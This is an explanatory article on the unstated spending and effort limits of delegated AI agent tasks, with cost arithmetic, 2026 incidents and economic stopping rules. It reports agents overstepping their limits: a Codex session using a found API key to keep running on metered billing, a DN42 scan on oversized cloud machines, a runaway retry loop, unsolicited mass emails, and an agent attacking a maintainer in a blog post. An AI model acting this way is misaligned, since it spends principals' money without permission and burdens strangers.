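# Implicit spending, resource and effort limits in delegated tasks

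## What does a request leave unsaid about cost?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by running code, searching files, calling other programs and sometimes buying things. The person or organisation it works for, known in economics as the principal, normally pays for all of this. Principals usually describe the result they want without stating a limit on the resources the agent may use, but they would still object past some point. That point is the implicit resource limit for the task.

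Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent with access to the shop's servers to "find out why the website is slow". The agent will use tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which providers usually charge for. It may finish in ten minutes or run overnight. It may rent cloud machines to simulate heavy traffic, subscribe to a monitoring service, or message two engineers, who then lose an afternoon to answering. The owner mentioned none of these. Most owners would accept a $2 charge but be furious at one for $2,000. Their limit lies somewhere in between, even if they couldn't say where until they saw the bill.

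*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents keep track of their budgets, distinguishes two kinds of budget. The internal budget covers what the agent's own computation uses, mainly tokens. The external budget covers what its actions use up in the world, such as money, time and stock. Other people's attention belongs there too. A single limit is enough for tokens, but each external resource needs its own. External resources also interact. In the study's simulated warehouse, holding more stock raises revenue but also fills the storage space. Use of one budget can also be completely unrelated to use of the other. A command that rents forty servers is perhaps thirty tokens long, so a principal who watches only the token count will see nothing unusual.

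For decades, operating systems have allotted memory and processor time to programs and killed those that take more, whatever the program is for. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts this kind of limit with a budget, which an agent has to reason about in light of what the goal is worth. The shop owner's unstated limit is a budget in this sense. It would be higher in the week before Christmas, and higher still if customers had begun to leave.

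### Why the limit goes unsaid

People leave cost limits unstated partly because both sides seem to share them already. An owner who asks a human technician the same question does not add that they shouldn't rent forty servers, because it is hard to imagine a technician doing that. People carry this habit over to agents, and developers design for it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models' behaviour, a model acting as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. This approach depends heavily on the agent's understanding of what the principal would mind.

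The owner may also have no figure to give. Until recently, as Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* points out, programmers paid a flat fee for their tools or nothing at all, so a single task had no price. A task given to an agent does have a price, but it depends on how the work goes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that users learn the final cost only when the task ends, and that they pay even if it fails. People seem to underestimate the cost. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the anecdote of one student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget.

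Users complain about how agents handle costs. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. A language model labelled each post by the part of the agent it concerned and whether the agent had met or undermined what the user cared about. Resource accounting came out worst of the 18 parts, with only 35.3% of the posts about it describing an agent that had met what the user cared about. People who post about costs are probably not typical of people who incur them, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents overspend.

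Nobody can list beforehand every route the agent might take. "Handle my travel", an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), settles neither a spending ceiling nor whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. The user could add rules for tickets and hotels, but the next trip would raise something else. Even a rule for the right category may give the wrong answer, because the right answer depends on facts that come to light only during the task. In an example from *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), an agent finds a discounted sneaker with a wide toe for a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes. Whether it should buy the pair unasked depends on how much the product page reveals about the fit, whether the shop takes returns, how the price compares with what the shopper usually pays, and whether the "last pair" warning is credible.

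### How the cost of a run builds up

An agent works in a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

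Small jobs take several requests to the model. In an example from Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, fixing one failing test takes five: the model reads the test file, reads the code under test, edits it, runs the tests and writes a summary. Each request contains everything that came before. The underlying programming interface keeps no memory between requests, so the caller always sends the full history, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic store the conversation so that later requests carry only the new messages. This reduces the data sent over the network, but the model's next reply is still based on the whole conversation.

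The arithmetic of rereading is simple and easy to underrate. Suppose the slow-website agent takes 20 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens of server logs, command output and reasoning. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the twentieth. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,000 × (20 × 21) / 2 = 420,000 tokens,

although only 40,000 of them were ever new. In general, *n* steps that each add *a* tokens make the model read *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Twice as many steps means nearly four times the reading.

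Providers reduce this cost with caching. When a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses the stored computation and charges less for that part. Anthropic's guide gives the reduced rate as a tenth of the normal input price, and for some models it is lower. Anthropic's price sheet for Claude Fable 5.1 lists $10 per million input tokens, $12.50 per million to cache text for five minutes, and $0.25 per million to read cached text. At those prices, the example works out as follows, excluding the model's output, which costs $50 per million tokens.

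| Steps | New tokens | Tokens read in all | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 110,000 | $1.10 | $0.27 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 420,000 | $4.20 | $0.60 |
| 40 | 80,000 | 1,640,000 | $16.40 | $1.39 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 10,100,000 | $101.00 | $4.98 |

Bolin writes that, with caching, the work of running the model grows in proportion to the conversation's length instead of its square. The bill still grows faster than that, because the provider charges something for every cached token at every step. In the table, that charge is about ten cents out of sixty at 20 steps and half the cost by 100 steps. With the older discount of a tenth, it would overtake the cost of new text after about 26 steps. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that rereading cached text was the largest item in the bills of the agent they examined most closely.

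The discount also expires, by default after five minutes for customers who pay by the token. If the website agent runs a ten-minute load test just before its twentieth step, the cache expires during the test, and processing the 38,000 tokens of earlier history again costs about 48 cents instead of one. Agents can shorten the history by replacing it with a summary, as Codex does automatically past a set length, but writing the summary requires reading the full history once more.

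Many agents can start others, called subagents, to do part of a job. Each subagent's steps add to the cost, and because it doesn't have the main agent's history, it sometimes rereads files that the main agent has already seen. Using a subagent can still save money when its work produces pages of output that the main agent doesn't need. Anthropic says a team of agents uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when each member plans its work before acting, and a member keeps using tokens until it is shut down. Subagents also make the total cost harder to see. The basic usage figure in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents is too low whenever an agent starts a subagent, so a developer who wants the true total has to read a different field.

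The budgets discussed so far are internal. An agent can also run up external costs through the user's credentials. Claude Code can run the command-line tools for Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and if the user is logged in, a command can start machines that are billed by the hour. The charges continue after the agent has written its final answer, until someone switches the machines off.

Whether a user notices a wasteful run depends on the payment plan. On a metered plan, each token adds to the bill. Anthropic reports that business customers of Claude Code spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and that nine users in ten stay under $30. On a flat subscription, the same work draws down an allowance, which for business teams refills over a five-hour window and a weekly one. The user pays no more for a wasteful run but may find the agent unavailable until the window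 resets. Neither plan covers the rented servers. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that on the day Anthropic released the model, he used $110.42 worth of tokens at metered prices, $99.26 of it in a single session, all within a subscription that costs $100 a month. A month later, Anthropic included the model in its more expensive subscriptions, up to half of their limits, and charged users of the cheaper ones for it through separate credits (Willison, 2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*). The same request could therefore cost one user nothing extra and add to another's bill, and the agent could not tell which from the wording.

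### Able, permitted, sensible

Discussions of agent spending often conflate ability, permission and good sense. An agent is able to spend when it holds a working card number, key or login. It has permission when the principal has agreed to the spending or would let the agent go ahead without asking. The spending is sensible when its likely benefit is worth the cost.

Suppose the shop's agent holds a cloud key that would let it rent fifty servers, and the owner has told it that anything under $200 is fine. The agent is able and allowed to run a $150 load test, but the test would waste money if the logs already show that one database query takes nine seconds. A $500 monitoring tool might be worth buying for a shop that loses sales every hour, but the agent should still ask first because it exceeds the $200 limit.

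Shimizu and colleagues draw much the same lines for shopping. They set aside "credential authority", meaning whether the agent can technically transact, and treat fit and permission as separate functions. Fit depends on the product and the user, while permission also depends on the evidence at hand. The value of the permission function is the furthest step the agent may take unasked: don't buy, ask first, or buy. A high fit score doesn't guarantee a high permission score. People seem to make a similar distinction. In a survey of 25,590 people that the paper cites, 74% would hand routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete the purchase alone.

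The easiest mistake is to treat ability as permission, since a working login looks like consent. The mistake gets easier as agents become more general. A key issued to let an agent read server logs may also let it order servers, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against inferring authority from the mere availability of an operation. The implicit resource limit is a matter of permission. It sets the most an agent may use, and an agent that uses that much on every task has misunderstood the limit almost as badly as one that exceeds it.

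The cheapest run isn't necessarily the best one. An agent that loads the shop's home page once, finds it quick enough and reports no problem wastes the few cents it spends, because the owner still has a slow website and now has a false report as well. Blunt usage caps can also cause waste. *Teaming Up with AI* describes users who hit a limit partway through a task and lose the tokens they have already spent on unfinished work. An agent that decides for itself when to stop may stop too early. Lin and colleagues applied a rule that ended a run once the model judged its task impossible. The rule saved many tokens on runs that were going to fail, but it also cut off a few that would have succeeded. Asking for approval at every step doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives work back to the owner, whose time the agent was partly meant to save.

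## What has happened when agents ran without a stated limit?

Some people have realized what their spending limit was only after seeing the charge on a credit card statement. Three cases from 2026 are described in enough detail to trace from the instruction to the bill: a scan of a hobby network, a batch of image analysis and a check of a company's ledger. In each, the principal gave an agent a goal and access to something that costs money, and apparently never told it how much the task was worth.

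### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run over the internet to practise the routing methods internet providers use. On 9 May 2026, an agent posted a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registration records. The agent's user, JertLinc, wanted it to join DN42 and index the network, which would mean probing it to see which machines and services responded. JertLinc had given the agent a key to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, and the agent had until the key expired the following week. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident from the perspective of the network's participants.

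The agent rented five AWS machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, and added load balancers. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. It then ran its deployment template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set. JertLinc noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card on the account $6,531.30. AWS eventually settled for $1,894. Lan Tian's post about the incident is filed under "Fun", and "bankrupted" in its title is probably an exaggeration.

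DN42 participants estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job, and the arithmetic supports them. DN42's block in the older IPv4 format has 2^18, or 262,144, addresses. A scanner sending only 1,000 probes a second can test one port (a numbered entrance for one kind of service) on every address in under five minutes, and a thousand ports on every address in three days, well inside the deadline. It would send less than one megabit per second, whereas the agent had provided for 20,000 megabits per second. DN42's block in the newer IPv6 format has 2^120 addresses, far too many to try one at a time at any speed, so larger machines would not have helped there either.

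Most of the $6,531 bill probably came from the duplicate deployments, the other services and network traffic, since the five machines cost only about $260 a day at AWS's list price of a little over $2 an hour each. DN42's participants may have added to the bill. Lan Tian recounts attempts to mislead the agent, to make it waste outgoing traffic (which AWS charges for), and to catch it in "tarpits", which keep an automated visitor busy with endless material. Nobody has worked out how much these attempts cost, so the bill may overstate what the agent would have spent without them.

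The agent did have some limits. Its instructions barred it from writing code in git repositories, where programmers store and share their work, and it followed this rule so literally that it asked strangers to write its registration for it. But it seems to have had no comparable limit on the price of the machines or the speed of the scan. The one-week deadline may have made matters worse, since a week sounds short if you haven't counted the addresses. According to InfoQ, JertLinc concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

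### The Codex session

In July 2026 a developer split a large job of analysing images and videos among ten sessions of OpenAI's Codex. All ten ran on a ChatGPT subscription, at the model's highest effort setting. The developer told each session to keep working until its batch was complete and listed several things it must not do, such as use the ChatGPT website. The list didn't mention OpenAI's metered service, because the developer had no plan to use it and never thought to forbid it.

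In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reports that a session used up its subscription allowance and the agent then wrote programs that sent the remaining work to the metered service. It paid with a key from the settings file of an application in the same folder. On 19 July, the programs made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. The average request cost 24 cents, so no single request would have looked alarming. OpenAI charged the developer's card three times to top up the account, for a total of $329.25.

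The developer had set a monthly limit of $600 for the organisation's account, with alerts at 80% and 100%. Spending in July reached $812.47; without the $453 day, it would have been about $360. The limit evidently worked only as an alert, since spending continued past it. Google billed the developer too, because the programs could also use its Gemini models. The developer's live product used the same Gemini key, so nobody can separate the agent's share of that bill, but the episode's total cost was somewhat more than $453.

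The calls did not appear in Codex's own request log because separate programs had made them. The developer found the charges on the billing dashboard. After years of working with Anthropic's Claude Code, the developer expected an agent to stop and ask before spending money, and admits to having trusted Codex to do the same without testing it.

The order of events is less certain than the post suggests. The developer's line citations place the first of the paid programs at the very beginning of the 4,439-line saved transcript and the notice about the exhausted allowance at the very end. The file may be out of order, or the notice may have appeared more than once. But the agent may also have switched to the metered service before its allowance ran out, in which case the limit did not prompt the switch. The billing evidence is firmer, because the developer kept invoices and a usage export, and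 OpenAI's support staff confirmed that calls made this way count as metered usage.

The agent did the work itself well. It even set up one stage to start only once all 1,367 results from the previous stage existed. The developer wanted what the money bought and might have agreed to pay for it at another time, but objected that the agent had spent it without permission. "I don't mind an agent spending money; I mind it deciding to", the developer wrote in reply to a comment. Another forum member pointed out that coding agents show the same persistence when one way of connecting to GitHub fails and they try a second or a third. Users generally welcome those attempts, which cost nothing.

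### The accounting agent

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes a case at an unnamed global financial-services provider whose agent reconciled anomalies in the company's accounting ledger. Pogorelec (2026) reports the resulting bill in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) explains the sequence of events in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

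The agent called a tool to format a record with a corrupted empty value, and the tool failed. The agent tried to correct the problem, failed again and kept trying, with more paid calls at each attempt. Although nobody had attacked the system, the agent made over 15,000 calls and ran up about $50,000 in charges in less than an hour. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

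A clerk with the same ledger would probably have tried two or three times, then put the record aside and told someone. The company had apparently given the agent neither a maximum number of attempts nor permission to leave a record unresolved. This was a runaway loop in the strict sense, because the agent repeated paid steps without progress and had no working stop condition.

The figures come to more than four calls a second at over $3 each. At $10 per million input tokens, a price from the top of the current range, $3.33 pays for a prompt of about 333,000 tokens, and a model needs much longer than a quarter of a second to answer a prompt that long. Either the agent had many calls running at once, or the expensive calls went to some other paid service. Churchill does not specify which. The difference matters because a loop that runs calls in parallel lacks the speed limit that comes from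 waiting for each answer.

Mandiant's involvement makes the case more credible than an anonymous post. But no company name, invoice or transcript is public, so outsiders cannot check it even partly, as they can the Codex bill.

### A budget that didn't help

According to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, Amazon recently used Claude to match author records with product listings in its store. The job had a budget but ran 860% over it, nobody noticed for five months, and the deployment failed. If the $1.8 million was the total cost, the budget was about $190,000. Two other projects overran by about $541,000 and $134,000. Amazon called these isolated examples from teams that were still learning.

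Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* blames a failed deployment of Claude Sonnet, a mid-priced model, but it is unclear how far this counts as an agent's mistake. The deployment could have been an agent planning its own steps, or an ordinary program that sent the model one record after another. The Next Web does not report that anyone gave Claude the budget figure. If the figure appeared only in a planning document, the model was working without a stated limit.

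People tend to notice these costs late and through the payment system. JertLinc learned of the bill from a card charge, and the Codex developer from a dashboard. In May 2026, The Register reported another surprise, a $30,000 invoice for Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models. AWS's automatic detector of unusual spending did not cover other companies' models on Bedrock, such as Claude, until 19 August (AWS, 2026).

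### How the bills grew

On an invoice these cases look much the same, but the money went in different ways.

| What drives the cost | How the cost grows | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| A loop without progress | With each repeat, while the task stays where it was | Accounting agent |
| Oversized means | With the size of what the agent rents and the hours it stays on | DN42 scan |
| A switch to another way of paying | At the normal rate for useful work, on a bill the principal isn't watching | Codex session |
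| Generated code that itself spends | At the speed of the program, whatever the agent is doing meanwhile | Codex session, DN42 deployment template |
| Multiplying subagents | With the number of agents running at once | No large bill with a solid primary source |

A loop without progress is the easiest of these to recognise while it is happening. The same error keeps appearing in the transcript, and each call is less useful than the last because the earlier ones have shown that the method doesn't work. In principle, the agent has enough information to know it should stop.

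An agent that uses resources too large for its task leaves no such trail. Every command in the DN42 deployment could have succeeded, and the transcript would have shown steady progress. The mistake was an early choice of machine, and to catch it someone had to compare the machine with the size of the network. Monitoring errors or the token count would not have helped.

The Codex session did the assigned work by roughly the method the developer had in mind, without getting stuck or being obviously extravagant. But billing moved from a subscription to a metered key, so the subscription's built-in ceiling no longer applied. Many people probably rely on that ceiling without thinking of it as a spending limit.

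Spending is harder to track when an agent writes code that makes the paid requests. Normally the model makes a tool call for each paid step, so the transcript is also a rough record of spending. But a program can make hundreds of paid requests after a single tool call, and the transcript then records only that the agent ran it. The DN42 template similarly let one short command order a whole new set of machines. A generated program also keeps spending after the agent has moved on to something else. While the Codex developer's first metered requests were still waiting for answers, the agent was already writing the program for the next stage.

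The evidence on subagents is much thinner. Anthropic's figure for teams of agents gives good reason to expect subagents to cause large bills, but the well-documented large bills have other causes. The ten Codex sessions don't count as an example, because the developer started them all deliberately. Two widely circulated stories, about a $47,000 loop and a $78,000 Codex bill, have no traceable primary source and shouldn't count as evidence unless an invoice or log becomes available.

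The categories overlap. The DN42 agent chose machines that were too large and then ordered them again, so its case is partly one of repetition. The Codex agent wrote code that changed the payment method. Neither bill has a clear single cause, and identifying one is probably unnecessary.

### Other people's time

A principal who worries only about spending will overlook an agent's use of other people's time. The DN42 agent tried to use volunteers' time first, by asking an administrator to create its registration records. The administrator told it to read the guide and closed the request. When the agent replied that it could not write code in repositories without its user's permission, the administrator told it to ask for that permission.

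DN42 has customs for the kind of scan the agent planned. Lan Tian explains that participants usually announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep the rate of requests reasonable. Many members don't object to scans that follow these rules, which in effect limit what one member may take from the others and are written down for anyone who looks. Some participants plainly enjoyed baiting the agent, so not all the time spent on the affair was wasted. Afterwards the community banned the agent and ruled that only real people may take part.

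Agents without a stated limit can also send large amounts of email, because each message costs almost nothing. AI Village, a project of the organisation Sage, runs a group of AI agents for hours every day and lets the public watch. On 25 December 2025 the agents' goal, which Willison quotes, was "Do random acts of kindness." They sent hundreds of unsolicited emails, many of them thank-you notes to well-known programmers. Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, replied furiously. According to AI Village's own summary, which It's FOSS reproduces, complaints from two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, led the agents to change course and build a prototype that people could opt into.

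If 300 people each spent two minutes on one of these emails, they lost ten hours in total, which a budget in dollars or tokens would not have measured. Gizmodo reports that Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the project on the grounds that people learn from watching how agents pursue open-ended goals. The defence has some merit, because this is one of the few episodes in which both the instruction and the agents' actions are on public record. It is less persuasive to the people who received the emails, because nobody had asked them to take part.

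Stated limits on money and time do not protect strangers' attention either. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reprints a message whose sender introduced itself as a Claude agent. The sender said it had a server, a metered model budget, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It said it was also forbidden to borrow its operator's identity, to forge documents or get round identity checks, or to claim to be human. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, had no connection with the task. If the message is what it appears to be, the operator had considered money, time and honesty but had set no limit on how much of strangers' attention the agent could take up.

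Volunteers who maintain open-source software bear more of this burden than most. Their projects invite anyone to report a security flaw, and a maintainer then works through the report with the sender. This arrangement relied on reports taking some effort to write. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes maintainers who describe a flood of AI-written reports that lack detail or contain no real flaw. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lets almost anyone search projects for bugs and submit the results automatically. Each additional report costs the sender a few cents, but a maintainer still has to read it.

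The burden on a maintainer can grow after the first exchange. In February 2026 an agent apparently running on OpenClaw proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the person behind the agent later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. It remains unclear how much the operator encouraged the agent's behaviour, so the case is weak evidence of how agents behave by default.

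*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes how an agent reassigned bug reports, posted made-up and unhelpful replies, and persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into the installer for Fedora, a Linux distribution. Maintainers had to find and undo the damage. This may be another case of an agent wasting volunteers' time, but it is even harder to classify because It's FOSS treats the Fedora account as stolen. If that is right, someone may have wanted the disruption, and the case has nothing to do with an unstated limit.

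The idea of an implicit limit is harder to apply when the burden falls on other people, because the limit depends on what the principal would mind. A principal who pays for tokens has a reason to care about how many are used, but no similar reason to care about a stranger's time. A careless principal might be happy for an agent to send strangers a thousand unwanted emails, and an agent that correctly inferred this would send them. The agent therefore has to consider separately what other people would put up with.

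### Thefts and unreported runs

The largest bills in the news mostly come from theft. In what security researchers call LLMJacking, criminals steal a company's access to AI models and use it or resell it. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports charges to victims of over $100,000 in a day and as much as $1 million in all. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes underground markets for the stolen logins. Thieves took a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits (The Hacker News, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000*, 2026).

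InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers found its access keys on a server. InfoQ discusses this case alongside the DN42 scan, which makes sense for an engineer because in both cases a key allowed unlimited spending. But the two cases have little in common when the question is what agents do with an unstated limit, because a thief knows that the owner would object.

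Futurism repeats a story that a company spent $500 million in one month on Claude, after giving employees licences with no usage limits. The only source is one consultant, who did not name the company. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers a great many people using a tool, so it is not evidence of what an agent does when it runs without a stated limit.

Attempts to count incidents do not yet give reliable totals. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* sorts 137 incidents in which agents damaged a real system, lost money or acted without authority. The text lists 19 of them under financial harm, which includes both runaway bills and trading agents that lost their owners' capital, but the accompanying chart shows 10. Either way, unexpected bills are a small part of the collection, and deletion of data and code is by far the largest. Cyera sells security products, so it has a reason to look hard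 for incidents, but no obvious reason to prefer one type over another.

Counts like this also can't show how common overspending is, because nobody publishes how many agent runs take place or how many end at a cost the principal would have accepted. Owners have little reason to post about a run that costs $3 and fixes the problem. Some overspending also goes unreported. A company that loses $50,000 to a loop has good reasons to keep quiet, and a user who pays $8 for a job worth $2 may never notice. The published cases therefore mostly show large, sudden, embarrassing overspending that someone was willing to write about.

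Even a very low failure rate would produce a steady supply of such stories. If people started a million agent runs a day and one in ten million ended in a bill like JertLinc's, there would be about 36 such bills a year, far more than have been well documented. A much higher rate would fit the published record equally well if most victims said nothing.

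## How much effort does a task deserve?

DN42's members could see immediately that $6,531 was too much to pay for scanning their network. To know what would have been reasonable, an agent needs a rule for when to stop. Economists and computer scientists developed one between the 1950s and the 1990s. The agent should continue as long as the expected improvement from the next step is worth more to the principal than the resources that step would use.

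Under this rule, money already spent doesn't matter, because it is gone either way. An improvement counts only if the principal has a use for it. The DN42 agent's extra bandwidth was probably worth nothing to JertLinc, since a far slower scan would have met the deadline.

### Good enough

Satisficing means deciding what would be satisfactory, examining the options one at a time and taking the first that qualifies. Herbert Simon described this procedure in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economists traditionally described a rational person as someone who compares every option and takes the best, but Simon objected that there was no evidence of people doing this in complex choices. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea to Simon's earlier book *Administrative Behavior*. Satisficing can save a great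 deal of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions, where the next sixteen moves could go about 10^24 ways, and had to examine fewer than 100 of them. Some researchers have since proposed satisficing as a way to make AI systems safer, for reasons that have little to do with saving effort.

Simon expected the standard for "satisfactory" to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they aren't. Searchers who keep failing can also widen the search to options they hadn't considered, and Simon considered them more persistent the more they did so instead of lowering their standard. If the Codex agent turned to the metered key because its allowance had run out, it was persistent in this sense, but the developer would have preferred it to stop with the batch half finished. The accounting agent neither widened its search nor lowered its standard.

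Satisficing doesn't specify how to set the standard for a good enough result. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, accepts satisficing as a description of how people and organisations behave, but notes that it never became a general method for deciding how they should behave. An exact answer exists for one kind of problem, the search for the best of several uncertain options.

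### What one more look is worth

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside and a fee for opening it. The searcher can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward. Each box has a reservation price, *z*, which is the reward she would need to have in hand already for opening the box to just break even. If we ignore delay, *z* is the value at which the fee equals the average amount by which the box's reward *x* would beat it, counting zero when it doesn't:

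*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)].

When all the boxes are alike, she stops as soon as she finds a reward above *z*.

Suppose the shop's agent is collecting quotes from packaging suppliers. Each quote would save the owner somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each costs *c* to obtain. If the best quote so far saves *z*, the next one beats it with probability (100 − *z*)/100, and by (100 − *z*)/2 on average when it does. The expected improvement is the product of the two, so the agent should stop at the *z* that solves

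(100 − *z*)² / 200 = *c*.

If a quote costs $2, *z* is $80. One quote in five saves more than that, so the agent can expect to need five. If a quote costs 50 cents, *z* rises to $90 and the expected number of quotes rises to ten. If quotes are free, *z* is $100 and the agent accepts nothing less than the maximum saving, so it keeps asking until it runs out of suppliers. An agent that doesn't count the principal's costs does the same, because it treats every search as free.

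Many agents will count only some of the cost. The table shows what happens when a quote costs the owner $2 but the agent thinks it costs something else.

| Cost per quote, as the agent counts it | Saving it holds out for | Expected number of quotes | Average saving found | Left for the owner after $2 a quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | $50 | 2 | $75.00 | $71.00 |
| $2.00 | $80 | 5 | $90.00 | $80.00 |
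| $0.50 | $90 | 10 | $95.00 | $75.00 |
| $0.125 | $95 | 20 | $97.50 | $57.50 |
| $0.005 | $99 | 100 | $99.50 | −$100.50 |

An agent that counts only a quarter of the true cost loses the owner just $5, but one that counts only a four-hundredth leaves the owner $100 worse off, even though it finds a slightly better supplier. An agent could plausibly make the larger error by counting the tokens in a command and ignoring the machines that the command rents.

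When the options differ, Weitzman's rule is to try the one with the highest reservation price first, and to stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every untried option. This can mean starting with an option that is worth less on average. In his example, a company can develop one technology that costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances, or another that costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The first project is worth far more on average, but the company should start with the second, because a success there would end the search. Starting with the second is only slightly better, with an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9 after discounting for delay.

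When every success is worth the same amount, the rule simplifies to trying whatever offers the best chance of success per dollar. Suppose the agent investigating the slow website can read the database log for 20 cents, with a 40% chance of finding the cause, or run a $150 load test with a 60% chance. The log costs 50 cents per expected success and the test costs $250. If the diagnosis is worth $200 to the owner, the agent should read the log, but it shouldn't run the test even if the log shows nothing.

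In Weitzman's model, a searcher must open a box before taking what is in it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets her take a box unopened, which saves the fee for opening it but risks disappointment. Making a small, reversible repair without testing it first is often a similar choice. Adding a missing database index may take less work than testing whether it would help.

Weitzman warns that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions, including that one box reveals nothing about the next. Repeated attempts at the same repair break that assumption, since each failure makes it more likely that the method can't work at all. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for an agent looking through records for a missing detail, and it fits retries equally well. If *p* is the chance that success is possible and *α* is the chance that any one attempt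 then succeeds, the chance of success after *k* failures is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

The accounting agent made over 15,000 calls, at an average cost of about $3.33 each. Suppose it had started with an 80% chance that the record was repairable and, if it was, a 50% chance of repairing it at each attempt. Its first attempt would have had a 40% chance of success. After four failures, the next attempt would have had a 10% chance, and after ten, about 0.2%. The fifth attempt would therefore have made sense only if a repaired record was worth more than $33, and the eleventh only if it was worth more than about $1,700.

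### The value of computation

An agent also spends money on its own reasoning, which changes nothing in the world until the agent acts on it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory of this case in the late 1980s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues as well as possible, minus the cost of that computation and any that follow. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

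According to Liu's (1999) summary of the theory in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, computation can fail this test by taking more time than it is worth or by being unable to change the decision. If the agent would repair the shop's nine-second database query whatever a load test showed, the load test has no value. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, built a program on this principle to play the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, even though theirs examined far fewer.

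Researchers now apply the same reasoning to language models. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) scores each point at which a model could stop, giving 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one and subtracting a penalty for each token used. If the penalty is 0.00001 per token, another 5,000 tokens of reasoning must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) extends the comparison to using tools and checking results, since both also take time.

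*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gives a model two thresholds for stopping, one for when it is confident in its answer and one for when the problem looks unsolvable. The accounting agent had nothing like the second threshold. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to predict how much effort a problem will take and to decide, before starting, whether to attempt it. Whether today's agents can make such predictions about real tasks is a separate question.

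*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that the best policy for deciding how long to deliberate will, on average, run no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Suppose the shop's agent has to choose between two hosting plans, and knowing for certain which was better would be worth $40 more than going by its current guess. If each test costs $2, the best policy runs at most 20 tests on average.

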